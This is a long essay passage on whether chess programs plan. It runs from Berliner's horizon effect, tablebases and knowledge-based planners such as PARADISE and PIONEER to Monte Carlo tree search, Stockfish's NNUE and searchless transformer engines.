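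Berliner gives an example in which this kind of bonus spoils the strategy it is supposed to imitate. White can open the h-file at any time by capturing a pawn, and Black cannot prevent it. White should first bring a rook to h1, perhaps move it up to h2 to make room for the other rook, and open the file once the rooks are ready. Berliner quotes a rule human players learn, that you shouldn't open a file until you are ready to use it.

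A three-ply program opens the h-file immediately. White captures, Black recaptures, and White's rook moves to h1, where it has the open file to itself. Black can challenge it with a rook on h8, but that is the fourth ply, which the program doesn't search. If White moves the rook to h1 first, Black replies with a rook to h8, and opening the file on the third ply gives White only a contested file. This line therefore scores lower, even though White could have kept the threat of opening the file for as long as it was useful. Berliner calls this the positive horizon effect. The program takes an advantage too early because its score doesn't include advantages it could take beyond its search depth.

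In another of Berliner's positions, an endgame, White can win easily by walking the king around through a3 and into Black's position. Berliner says every program of the time would search five plies and move the king to e3, because the evaluation function rewards a king in the centre. On the next move the king is already on its highest-scoring square, but White has to move, so the king steps back to d2 or f3. Berliner compares such programs to a hill climber who has reached the top and can only look for the smallest step down.

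Berliner proposed choosing the destination first. The program would identify two Black pawns that no other pawns protected and treat the squares from which White's king could attack them as targets. It would then move the king repeatedly, with Black passing every turn, to check whether a path existed. Alpha-beta engines use a pass to discard branches, but Berliner wanted to use a series of passes to find a route to a goal, which is much closer to how the club player thought about d5.

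Berliner believed that programs could not reach master strength without global goals of this kind, or while the work of searching grew exponentially with each extra ply. He was wrong about the strength, because Deep Blue, which Marsland and Björnsson credit with searching 50 to 100 billion positions for each move, beat the world champion 23 years after his thesis. Marsland and Björnsson still thought long-term planning was "totally missing" from the programs of 1997. In their view, deep search gave the programs some notion of a plan, but often a superficial and short-sighted one, and a well-prepared human with an unusual style could make even the best of them look like beginners.

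### Hyatt's argument and the tablebases

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engines Cray Blitz and Crafty, did not accept that anything important is missing. In the TalkChess thread where Czub argued with Shawul, Hyatt supported the view that strategy is a substitute for calculation, using noughts and crosses as his example. Nobody needs a strategy for that game because it is easy to work through all of it, and a chess player who could see to the end of the game wouldn't need one either.

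Endgame tablebases make it possible to check this for positions with only a few pieces. A tablebase is a database that gives the result of every position with a certain set of pieces, assuming perfect play. Programmers build it backwards, starting with all the checkmates. They then mark every position from which one move leads to a won ending, then every position in which all the defender's moves lead to such positions, and so on. When no more positions can be marked as won or lost, the rest are draws. A program using the finished table looks up the result of each legal move and picks the best. It needs no search beyond the first ply, much like the machine that played Nim.

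Perfect play of this kind can look like a very long plan. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022) shows a position in which White, with a rook against a bishop and a pawn on f6, needs 273 moves to reach a clearly won ending. White's king runs round behind the pawns to h6 and down to f2, which it reaches after 129 moves. It then goes back through h6 and f8 to the queenside, threatens mate and finally wins the bishop. The table gives the number of moves left before White can convert the advantage, with no explanation of the route. Each correct move reduces that number by one. So Hyatt is right about positions that a table covers. A program can play them perfectly with no strategy and no aim that a person could put into words.

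Tables cover very little of chess. Lichess' *Op1*, which describes the largest public collection, gives about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. The collection takes up 63 tebibytes and contains 1.3% of the eight-piece positions, though these include about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in real games. Lichess does not expect a complete eight-piece set in the foreseeable future. A game starts with 32 pieces, and Shannon's estimate of 10^43 possible positions is more than 10^26 times the eight-piece total. No engine can search the whole game, so the condition in Hyatt's argument is almost never met.

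Even in a simple ending, an engine can find a winning move without calculating the win. ChessBase also gives a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black can force mate in 370 moves, but only by starting with a rook move to a2. A strong engine with six-piece tablebases chose that move after a minute on a laptop, but scored the position as only slightly better for Black. The engine had not calculated the win, so its choice was strategic by Hyatt's definition, as are almost all the moves that engines play.

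An engine, however, fills the gap with an evaluation function, which scores the positions where its search stops. A person who cannot calculate to the end may instead decide to attack on the queenside and let that decision determine the next ten moves. Hyatt's argument explains why a program can play well without a plan, and it may also explain why people need plans. Graham Laight makes a similar suggestion in the forum discussion *Making A Plan* (Laight), where he describes plans as a framework for human thought and says that most engines simply pick the least bad move. Neither argument shows that an evaluation function is a plan.

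Deeper search turns strategic problems into tactical ones. Later in the thread with Shawul, Dann Corbit described a well-known set of test positions chosen for their strategic ideas, with no apparent tactical win. Stronger engines later found that some of these positions were winning outright, and that in others a deep tactic refuted the recommended move. Van Reek, Uiterwijk and van den Herik (1998) tested three programs, one of them Hyatt's Crafty, on 24 positions that called for short-, medium- or long-range planning. The best program, M-Chess 7, made no mistakes in tactics or positional play and scored 73% on strategy. They predicted that better hardware and software would make computers supreme in long-term planning too. Such a test shows whether a program finds the move that a good plan would lead to, but not whether it found the move by planning or by searching deeply enough not to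 need a plan.

Complete knowledge of endgames with six or fewer pieces makes little practical difference. In a 2026 TalkChess discussion, *Tablebase suggestion*, the user Jouni reported a match of 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The version with tablebases scored 50.18%, an advantage of about one Elo point, which is within the margin of error. Either Stockfish already played those endings almost perfectly using search and evaluation, or the games were decided before the tables became useful.

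### Which tests alpha-beta search passes

Alpha-beta search represents future positions literally. The engine sets each one up in memory and scores it, and the scores determine the move. If the −0.1 in the two-move example becomes −0.7, the first reply to B no longer rules B out, so the engine has to examine the other 29 replies and may play B. Alpha-beta search therefore counts as look-ahead, which requires only that the engine represent future positions and that those representations influence its choice.

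Alpha-beta search does worse on generality. An evaluation function is more general than a move, but it applies to everything the engine does. A knight manoeuvre to d5 and a pawn storm on the other side of the board both raise the same score, and the function cannot make one of them the aim of the next five moves. The search relates the lines it considers only by comparing their final scores.

To test for duration, an experimenter would copy the engine in the middle of a manoeuvre, empty the copy's transposition and history tables, and give it enough extra time to reach the same depth as the original. If the copy usually chooses the same moves, the stored results were only saving time. Small differences would not be surprising, because the order of moves affects which lines an engine reduces. A commitment would have a more definite effect, because a player who has adopted one of two equally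 good plans tends to stay with it, and a newcomer could not work out which one it was by analysing the present position. Stockfish's table entries and history credits could not store such a decision.

An engine changes course easily, which might look like revising a plan. If Black blunders while White's knight is on c2, on its way to d5, the engine will drop the manoeuvre and take the win as soon as the search finds it. If Black's bishop comes to g5 and makes e3 unsafe, the engine may send the knight through b4 instead. It may also send the knight back to e1, where it just came from, if that scores a hundredth of a pawn higher.

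## Programs built to make explicit plans

An alpha-beta engine can move a knight back to the square it has just left because it stores nothing that commits it to continuing a manoeuvre. In the 1970s and early 1980s, a few researchers wrote programs that did store something like such a commitment. The clearest example is PARADISE (Pattern Recognition Applied to Directing Search), which David Wilkins wrote in Lisp at Stanford University. In *Using Plans in Chess*, Wilkins (1979) asked how far knowledge could replace search in choosing a move.

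### How PARADISE makes a plan

PARADISE starts by analysing the position without trying any moves, using about 200 production rules, each pairing a pattern with an action. A simplified rule might propose trapping an enemy piece if it has no safe square to go to and a friendly piece can attack it. Wilkins grouped the rules into knowledge sources, one for each concept. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Paradise* mentions checkmates, forks, skewers and trapped pieces. In a skewer, a piece attacks a valuable enemy piece, which has to move away and expose another behind it.

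The analysis produces plans in a special plan language. A plan can contain specific moves, goals that leave the move open, and branches for different replies by the opponent. In one of Wilkins's examples, White gives up a knight as a decoy so that a rook can skewer Black's king and rook.

| Situation | What the plan contains for White |
|---|---|
| At the start | Move the knight to the decoy square |
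| Black's knight takes it | Move the rook safely to d7 |
| Black's king then moves away | Capture the rook behind it |
| Black does anything else after the rook move | Capture the king |
| Black does not take White's knight with the knight | Use White's knight to capture the rook, king or queen |

Nobody captures a king in chess, so the fourth row only records that Black has to answer the check. The plan fits in a few lines of code and is a small tree, the kind a player needs against an opponent. A complete plan for three White moves contains 931 decisions. This one is much smaller because it groups Black's replies by whether they affect White's purpose, so thirty different replies can share one branch.

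Each plan also has attributes that help the program decide which plan to try first. THREAT estimates what the plan will win. With the usual piece values, losing a knight and winning an undefended rook gives −3 + 5 = +2. SAVE is the material the plan rescues from an opponent's threat, and LOSS is what White gives up by starting the plan, for instance by moving a piece that was guarding another. LIKELY roughly estimates the chance of success from the number of times the opponent gets a free choice of move. The decoy plan has a LIKELY value of 0, the best possible, because Black is under threat throughout.

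For each idea, PARADISE keeps the gain separate from the risk, whereas an evaluation function would add all of this into one number.

### Following a plan, expanding it and giving it up

PARADISE then searches to check whether the plan works. Suppose it has tried the knight move and Black's capture. The plan's next item is the goal SAFEMOVE, which here means moving the rook to d7 without losing it. If the rook can go there safely, the program makes the move immediately. The plan already supplies the next step, so the program doesn't analyse the new position with its rules.

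If the rook would not be safe on d7, PARADISE expands the goal. It calls its knowledge sources for making a square safe, which look for ways to do so, such as capturing the piece that guards d7 or luring it away. PARADISE adds anything they find to the plan, ahead of the rook move. If they find nothing, or if Black's reply has made the remaining goals pointless, PARADISE abandons the plan and either tries another or analyses the position again.

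PARADISE has no depth limit and searches for as long as a plan keeps working. Wilkins reports combinations as deep as 19 plies. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search to that depth would score about 6 × 10^14 end positions. PARADISE can search this deep because it leaves out most legal moves, which have nothing to do with the plan. Excluding moves because the program has found no purpose for them is much closer to Bratman's filter than late move reductions are.

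In this plan, the knight sacrifice is a means to the rook move to d7, and PARADISE records it as such. The two rook moves that came from separate bonuses had no such connection. If a programmer deleted PARADISE's rules about skewers, the rook move would drop out of the plan, and so would the sacrifice, because Black can simply take the knight.

The plan also persists within a single search, before White makes a move on the board. After Black's capture, PARADISE considers the rook move because of a decision it made two plies earlier. A fresh copy of the program, given only the new position, would have to find the idea from scratch and might find a different one. Nobody found out whether PARADISE would have kept its plans from one real move to the next, because it never played whole games.

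### The test on 92 positions

Wilkins tested the program on 92 of the first 100 positions in *Win at Chess*, a collection of tactical puzzles. He compared it with CHESS 4.4, a leading search program from Northwestern University, and with a human class A player (rated 1800 to 1999 in the American system). PARADISE-2 is a revised version of PARADISE.

| Solver | Share solved | Positions, out of 92 |
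|---|---|---|
| PARADISE | 75% | 69 |
| PARADISE-2 | 97% | 89 |
| CHESS 4.4 | 83% | 76 |
| Class A player | 83% | 76 |

PARADISE's trees averaged 38 positions, while those of CHESS 4.4 averaged about 28,500, or 750 times as many. PARADISE's average is close to the 44 positions that de Groot's master considered, which supports the view that a player who knows what to look for needs very little search.

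It is weaker evidence that PARADISE was the better chess player. Wilkins had used 21 of the positions while developing the program. If the original version solved all 21, it solved 48 of the other 71, or 68%. The 97% score came from a revised version tested on the same positions. New positions would have been a fairer test of the revision.

Steven Edwards (2005), who wrote a planning program of his own, pointed out on the Computer Chess Club forum that PARADISE was also allowed more time than its rivals, 45 minutes for a problem instead of 5. According to Chessprogramming Wiki, it took an average of three minutes and 33 seconds for each problem it solved, on a PDP-10 computer. That is between five and six seconds for each of the 38 positions it examined. CHESS 4.4 must have examined at least about 95 positions a second to get through 28,500 in five minutes. The programs ran on different machines,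 so their speeds can be compared only roughly, but PARADISE clearly spent far more time on each position.

Puzzles also suit a program like PARADISE because every position in the book has a winning combination, so the program can keep trying plans until one succeeds. Most positions in a real game have no such combination, and the player still has to move. PARADISE had little to guide it in those positions, since it lacked rules for quiet play and especially for endgames, and Chessprogramming Wiki concludes that it could not play a complete reasonable game. When van Reek and colleagues later divided planning by range, they described short-term planning as dominated by tactics. PARADISE's plans are nearly all tactical in this way, even those that run to 19 plies, and differ from the plans Czub found missing in chess engines, which concern where to put the pieces and why.

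### A king's walk around the pawns

Wilkins used an endgame to show where search alone would fail. Blocked pawns stop the king from advancing, but it can win by walking around them and attacking the enemy pawns from the other side. A person sees this almost at once. A program that searches every line to a fixed depth misses it even at 20 plies, which give the king only ten moves. If the king captures its first pawn on its eleventh move, the capture comes on ply 21, so a 20-ply search rates the winning route no higher than aimless king moves.

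Choosing the target first, as Berliner proposed, makes the problem small, because it is easy to find a path for one king on a board of 64 squares. The program can then check whether the opponent has time to stop the king.

A present-day engine, however, can find the walk in this example by search. If all the pawns are blocked and only the kings can move, there are at most 64 × 63 × 2 = 8,064 different positions, counting whose turn it is. The lines of a 20-ply search keep returning to the same few thousand positions, and a transposition table lets the engine recognise them. Wilkins was right about the depth and right that a human needs an aim here, but another kind of solver may not need one.

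Harder cases of this type remained. In a panel paper by Levinson, Hsu and colleagues (1991), *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence*, Tony Marsland describes positions in which the pieces are confined to a few squares and a player can make progress only with a freeing move that loses material at first. His example is a 1979 game between the programs Duchess and Chaos, which he thought was still beyond brute-force search. The transposition table helps less here, because the freeing move looks bad until something much later justifies it.

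PARADISE could not have played the king's walk either. It could set a goal and leave the route open, as the walk required, but nobody had written the rules for that kind of ending. Each new kind of position needed its own knowledge, and this was the main difficulty for all programs of this kind.

### Pitrat's program and failed plans

Two years before Wilkins's paper, the French researcher Jacques Pitrat had published a program that uses plans to search for combinations. Like PARADISE, it analyzes the position and forms plans before trying any moves. Its most interesting feature is its handling of failed plans.

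Suppose White plans to fork the king and queen with a knight on e7, but a bishop guards that square. An alpha-beta search would give the line a low score, because White loses a knight for nothing, and go on to the next move. The score doesn't record that the bishop was the reason the line failed. A program that repairs plans identifies the bishop as the obstacle and looks for a way to remove it. It might find a threat that forces the bishop to move, or a sacrifice that the bishop must capture, and add this to the plan before the knight move.

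Pitrat's program keeps a record of its goal while it searches, unlike the program that kept giving up pieces for Berliner's trapped bishop. It therefore passes the test of revision, because it changes its method for a reason while keeping the same goal.

The weakness is that programmers must write code for each repair, such as blocking a line, luring away a guard or opening a file. Each repair can also be tried at many points in a plan, so a carelessly designed program would replace one explosion of possibilities with another. Pitrat confined the program to combinations, where threats leave the opponent few choices. Berliner and the computer scientist Murray Campbell, who later worked on Deep Blue, took up similar problems in pawn endings, where a program must decide which of several plans is most promising and when to stop following one. Berliner later wrote that they ran into great difficulties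 even in this tiny domain, though they had considerable success.

### Botvinnik's PIONEER

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion and electrical engineer, wanted a program that would choose its moves as a master does. He published the idea around 1970 and worked on the program, called PIONEER, with a group of mathematicians in Moscow for more than 20 years.

PIONEER's basic unit is a trajectory, the path a piece would follow to reach a target. Around each attacking trajectory, the program collects the trajectories of other pieces that could support the attack or interfere with it. Reznitsky and Chudakoff (1990), who worked on the program, call each such group of pieces and paths a chain. PIONEER examines only moves that belong to a chain, with the intermediate goal of winning material, so its search trees are narrow and deep. The knight's journey from f3 to d5 fits this scheme well. The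 route through e3 is one trajectory, the bishop's move to g5 belongs to another that interferes with it, and the detour through b4 is a third.

On paper, this is an explicit plan in the full sense, and PIONEER was more ambitious than PARADISE because Botvinnik meant it to play the whole game. But it never played a game in public. The organisers of the 1977 world computer championship invited it to Toronto, but according to Chessprogramming Wiki, nobody ever got it ready to compete. In 1990, Reznitsky and Chudakoff still described it as too slow for tournament conditions, though they also wrote that in their experiments it chose moves and followed lines as a highly rated player would.

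Berliner did not believe this. In an angry article that circulated on the internet in 1994, *Playing Computer Chess in the Human Style*, he accused Botvinnik of "manicuring", that is, adjusting a program until it handles a few chosen examples and very little else. Berliner admitted having done the same in about 1969, when he prepared his program's openings until it could beat Greenblatt's.

Berliner pointed to errors in PIONEER's published tree for a famous endgame study by Richard Réti, one of the program's showpieces. In the study, White's king seems too far away to stop Black's pawn or help its own, but White draws by moving the king diagonally, so that each step serves both aims. The tree has only 28 positions, which looks like very efficient planning, but in one branch Black moves the king to a square where a pawn can take it, and the program takes it. In another branch, Black's king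 moves to the same square and the pawn doesn't take it. Berliner added that any good program of the time, searching nine plies with a hash table, would have solved the study in a few seconds.

A later example came from a game between Garry Kasparov and Zoltán Ribli. Botvinnik's published analysis of it stops where White has supposedly reached the goal, but Black then has a queen check that wins a rook. The translator noticed the mistake, and a footnote in the journal attributed it to an error in the subroutine for finding forks.

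Berliner was a rival with his own program to promote, and his draft contained at least one mistake. He wrote that Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, could solve the Kasparov position only piece by piece. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who built the machine, replied that the current version found the whole refutation in tournament time, about three minutes, and Berliner corrected the text. The correction weakens Botvinnik's case more than Berliner's, because a machine with no trajectories had worked out the longest line, which runs to 31 plies, while PIONEER stopped one move before losing a rook.

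Botvinnik explained the lack of games in an interview quoted in a Usenet discussion between Vardi, d'Arcy and Collier. He said that mathematicians who did not play chess had written about 60,000 lines of Fortran full of mistakes. The group had 16 hours of computer time a week, and one tree of variations took six or seven hours, so they could run only two trees a week and had to wait seven days to see whether a correction had worked. These conditions would have slowed work on any chess program, and they also mean that the claim about master-like trees rests on very few trees. Berliner says that in 1989 Botvinnik turned down an offer of a machine 100 times faster and paid travel to enter the world championship in Canada.

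The method did work outside chess. In the preface to *Computers in Chess* (1984), Botvinnik says that his group, which belonged to an institute for electrical energy, was asked to schedule repairs at power stations. They finished a program called PIONEER-2 in a few months, and in October 1980 it drew up a monthly plan for the power system of central Russia in 40 seconds. Botvinnik took this as a different kind of validation. The result gives some support to the method as a way of cutting down large searches, but repair scheduling, unlike chess, has no opponent trying to exploit flaws in the plan.

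Berliner made much the same point about chess. He thought a program needs a plan to keep its search pointed in one direction, but that no plan can anticipate everything that may go wrong, so "one needs to have a search to act as devil's advocate." PARADISE and Pitrat's program both included such a search. Berliner judged Pitrat's program, which took a few months' work, considerably better than PIONEER at textbook problems.

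### Planner

Jonathan Schaeffer tried to add plans to an ordinary search in his 1983 program, Planner. Michael Yee explains, in the forum thread where Edwards commented on PARADISE, that Planner looks at the position, picks plans such as a kingside attack or a knight on f5, and turns them into bonuses for particular pieces on particular squares. It then adds these bonuses to the score of each line it searches, in a way that depends on the moves made along the way.

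In the earlier example, the knight on f3 is seven plies away from d5. If Planner picks d5 as an aim and gives it a bonus of 0.2, a seven-ply search will start moving the knight there unless another line is better by more than 0.2. The search can still choose to go through e3 or b4, or to take a rook if Black leaves one hanging.

This is a bonus, like the ones for rooks on open files, but those apply in every game. Planner adds this one only because it has decided that d5 matters in this position, and without that decision there would be no reason for the retreat to e1. Planner therefore does well on generality and influence. It does less well on duration, at least as Yee describes it, because the bonuses depend on the position at the start of the search, and every real move starts a new search.

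A score that depends on the path can reward White for doubling rooks before opening a file, which a score for the final position alone cannot do. But a result in the transposition table may then be wrong for a different path to the same position, so the engine loses some of its speed.

The University of Alberta's *AI Publications 1983* lists two papers by Schaeffer. One is about Planner, which hardly anyone adopted, and the other introduces the history heuristic, which engines still use.

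### Why programmers chose search

Berliner, who believed in human-style programs all his life, gave one of the best arguments against relying on knowledge alone. In one of Botvinnik's examples, an ending with bishops and pawns, White is losing despite being a pawn ahead. If Black has an extra pawn on h7, Black can no longer win. Berliner estimated that a program would need 20 pages of code to tell the two positions apart without searching, while searching about 20 more positions would be enough. Chess has many thousands of such details, and a program that relied on knowledge alone would need code to handle them.

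Expert knowledge was also less reliable than it seemed. In the 1991 panel paper, Hsu reports that strong players revised Deep Thought's evaluation function several times without much improvement, and sometimes made the machine worse. He preferred to set the weights using statistics from master games. But more speed nearly always helped, and a programmer could measure the gain by having the machine play a few hundred games.

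Berliner's own work also shifted from knowledge to search. His early program CAPS relied on knowledge and, by his own account, probably played worse than a weak club player. He then led the development of Hitech, a machine built around fast search, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Berliner Was a Pioneer in Computer Chess* (2017) credits it as the first computer to reach the rank of senior master.

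Tournaments encouraged work on search speed. A program that searches 10% faster can do slightly better in the next tournament, while one that only solves puzzles cannot enter. Schaeffer complained on the panel that competition rewarded small improvements in speed over long projects, such as programs that learn, and that computer chess had become engineering. He expected the usual methods to be inadequate against the world champion for a long time, but Deep Blue won its match six years later.

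Deep search won fairly as a way of playing strong chess on the computers of the time. PARADISE still had plans, which anyone could print out, and the success of deep search doesn't turn Deep Blue's search into a plan with aims. That success refutes Berliner's early belief that master strength requires such aims. It is weaker evidence against explicit plans as a help to search, because PARADISE had one main author and a slow computer, and no version of it received the years of tuning that went into the search programs.

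By 1991 Wilkins had lost interest in chess as a test. On the same panel he said that the game was small enough for brute force to dominate, and he recommended Go, where a successful symbolic program "would have to plan" and use goal-directed search. Nobody has built a symbolic program that plays Go at the highest level. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined tree search with neural networks trained on games. It had no plan language and no rules about what to aim for.

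## What neural-network engines compute

AlphaGo had learned partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero then applied the method to chess, starting with no knowledge of the game except the rules. In a 100-game match against the Stockfish of the time, AlphaZero did not lose a game, though it searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish searched 70 million.

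Leela's network guides a Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero's did, while Stockfish's network scores positions for an alpha-beta search. In a third, still experimental design, a network chooses the move without any search.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one position at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree to a position the network has not yet evaluated. The network returns a value for that position, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, and a probability for each legal move. The program then goes back up the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value. It reverses the value's sign at every ply, because what is good for White is bad for Black. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs, which finished each pass by playing out a quick, partly random game. AlphaGo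 Zero and AlphaZero dropped this step.

On the way down, the program always follows the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions evaluated so far after the move, from the viewpoint of the player making it. P is the probability the policy network gave the move before any search. N is the number of visits to the position before the move, and n is the number of those visits that continued with the move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. Braun (2026) sets it to 1.5 in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*.

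Suppose a position with White to move has had 100 visits, so √N is 10.

| Move | Q | P | n | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 60 | 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.12 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.5 × 0.10 × 10 / 6 = 0.25 | 0.30 |

The other 35 visits went to moves with lower totals. The program visits B next because five visits are not much evidence about it, even though A has the better average and the network gave A five times the probability. If the new position is worth −0.25 to White, B's average drops to 0 and its total to 0.215. A's total is now 0.224, so the next visit goes to A. If the new position is worth +0.35, B's total is 0.315 and it gets another visit. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which at this point is A.

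A single good reply is enough to refute a chess move, and an average over the replies can reflect this because the search visits the best reply most often. Suppose Black has ten replies to a move, nine worth +0.3 to White and one worth −0.8. Minimax values the move at −0.8, while the average after one visit to each reply is +0.19. The search chooses Black's moves by the same rule, from Black's viewpoint, so most later visits go to the −0.8 reply. After 90 more visits there, the average is −0.70. Silver, Hubert and colleagues suggest that averaging also suits a neural network, because errors in its values tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can pass the largest error to the top of the tree.

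This is look-ahead, like alpha-beta search, but far more selective. PARADISE ignored moves for which it had found no purpose. A policy network gives a move a low probability because searches in similar positions seldom visited such moves, and the network attaches no purpose to the moves it favours.

### What the program keeps after a move

Suppose a search made 800 visits. Of these, 500 went to the move White plays, and 300 of those continued to the reply Black chooses. The position after that reply becomes the top of the new tree. The program keeps everything below it, including the visit counts, averages and probabilities, and discards the rest. If Black instead chooses a reply with only four visits, the new search has almost nothing to reuse.

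The inherited visits can favour the line the program already predicted. If 240 of the 300 visits went to a knight move, that move starts well ahead, and when time is short a slightly better move may not overtake it, whereas in alpha-beta search it would. This is a weak kind of persistence. The tree contains no record that White has decided to put a knight on d5, and a copy of the program that started with an empty tree could make up the difference with more time, as with Stockfish's stored results.

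According to the *Alphazero Primer* from the Leela project (Lc0), the network's input describes the seven previous positions as well as the current one. Leela's network could therefore respond differently to the same position depending on how the game reached it. In the test for duration, the newcomer would have to see the position without this history.

### Training a network on search results

AlphaZero started with random weights and played 44 million games of chess against itself, searching 800 visits for every move. For each position it stored the share of visits that each move received and the final result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

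loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here v is the result the network predicted, π is a move's share of the visits, p is the probability the network gave that move, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The second part is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.

Take the rook on a1 again. An untrained network might favour the capture of the defended pawn until a search finds that Black recaptures.

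| Move | Network's probability | Share of 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Rook takes the defended pawn | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Rook to d1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A pawn move | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With natural logarithms, the second part of the loss is 1.46. It would fall to 0.61 if the network's probabilities matched the shares. Training moves the probabilities toward the shares, so the next time a similar position comes up, the network gives rook to d1 a higher probability before any search. The search had to examine the recapture to produce these shares, but the network receives only the three shares, not the recapture or any other line of play. It may learn to work out the recapture, or it may learn a pattern that lowers the probability of such captures.

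The improved network then guides the next round of searches. These spend fewer visits on the capture, search the better lines more deeply and produce better visit shares for the network to imitate. After many rounds, a single pass through the network can reflect what a long series of searches found. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, confirm that Leela's policy learns from visit shares and its value from final results.

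The value output can reflect events far beyond the end of any search. Suppose that, of 1,000 training games with a certain kind of blocked position, White won 700, drew 200 and lost 100. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result:

(700 × 1 + 200 × 0 + 100 × −1) / 1,000 = 0.60

A search that stops at such a position 12 plies ahead will score it at about 0.60, even if the wins usually come 60 plies later. Shannon's term for a rook on an open file served the same purpose, but he had to guess its weight. The learned figure depends on how well both sides played the rest of those games, and it doesn't show how White should win.

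### Stockfish's small network

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced in August 2020 that the engine could now score positions with a neural network. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", a design that came from computer shogi (Japanese chess).

An alpha-beta engine scores so many positions that a network like Leela's would be much too slow. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) explains that the engine's own network saves time because a move changes only a small part of the position. In Stockfish's original design, each input describes where a piece stands relative to a king. If White's knight goes from f3 to e1, the program subtracts the weights for a knight on f3 from its running totals, adds those for a knight on e1, and leaves the other pieces alone. A few small layers turn the totals into a score. Newer versions also have inputs for threatened pieces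 and pairs of pawns. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish 18 could search more than 500 million positions a second, over 6,000 times AlphaZero's speed.

The first Stockfish networks learned to predict the scores that a moderately deep search would give, which is why *Chess AI* (2021) describes the network as a "search depth multiplier". If a network could perfectly predict the result of an eight-ply search, a 12-ply search that used it would return the same scores as a 20-ply search. Real networks only approximate this. The network improves the scores of the positions where the search stops, but it doesn't output moves or aims, so Stockfish does no better on the tests for a goal-directed plan than it did with a hand-written formula.

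### Chess without search

A network trained on the results of a search may be able to play without searching. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion scores, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They trained transformers to predict the score from the position and the move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted score. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

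In the Chessformer work of 2026, Monroe and colleagues instead used games in which Leela had searched 600 positions per move to train a network of 191 million parameters. One version of their program runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. It needs about 1/56 of the computation per move that the largest network of Ruoss and colleagues does. The other version evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best result. That is a one-ply search, like the Nim machine's, although people usually call both versions "searchless".

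| Player | Search during play | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, 400 visits | Monte Carlo | 2470 |
| Leela with an older network, policy only | None | 2292 |
| Leela with an older network, 400 visits | Monte Carlo | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | None | 2299 |
| Chessformer, policy only | None | 2374 |
| Chessformer, value only | One ply | 2466 |
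| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds a move | Alpha-beta | 2935 |

The two Chessformer ratings come from a separate tournament, which Monroe and colleagues linked to the first by fixing the rating of the largest Ruoss network at 2299. Small differences between ratings from the two tournaments mean little.

None of these figures is comparable to a grandmaster's official rating. The network that scored 2895 against people on Lichess scored only 2299 against other programs there. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for this reason and point out that nobody has tested such networks at the slow time limits of serious tournaments. The only result they found outside online play and engine tournaments was a five-game exhibition against a player rated about 2100. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that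 Leela's network, using a single pass per move, won all five games.

Search still adds a great deal. Braun trained one network for two and a half days and tested it with different amounts of search.

| Searches per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1658 |
| 100 | 2456 |
| 1,000 | 2925 |
| 10,000 | 3114 |
| 100,000 | 3251 |

The first hundred visits added 798 points, about as much as the next 99,900. If the network had already fully learned what a 100-visit search would find, running that search could not have added so much.

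Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why training a network to imitate a search prepares it poorly for playing without one. The visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a searchless player, because a move that wins with precise follow-up may be bad for a player who will miss it. The training games also come from a stronger player, so a network playing without search reaches positions it seldom saw in training. When they retrained a Chessformer network on games it played against itself without search, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

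### Trained judgement or absorbed planning

One reading of these results is that a network without search evaluates positions and moves very well but has no plan. It receives a position, carries out a fixed sequence of calculations and returns probabilities or scores. Ruoss and colleagues write that their program cannot explicitly plan ahead and solves multi-move puzzles only because its estimates are good enough at each move.

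Ruoss and colleagues also found a weakness that fits this reading. Their training data gave every forced mate a score of 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty. In one game the program could have mated in three but chose a knight check that led to mate in five. On the next move it might not have continued toward the same mate, because other winning lines scored just as well and it had no record of the one it had started. It sometimes played aimlessly in won positions and even drew or lost. They fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%.

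A player who had decided on one of the mates would have carried it out. But a program can also finish the game without keeping a decision from one move to the next, provided its scores measure progress, as endgame tablebase scores do. Leela's network has an extra output that estimates how many moves remain, which could serve a similar purpose.

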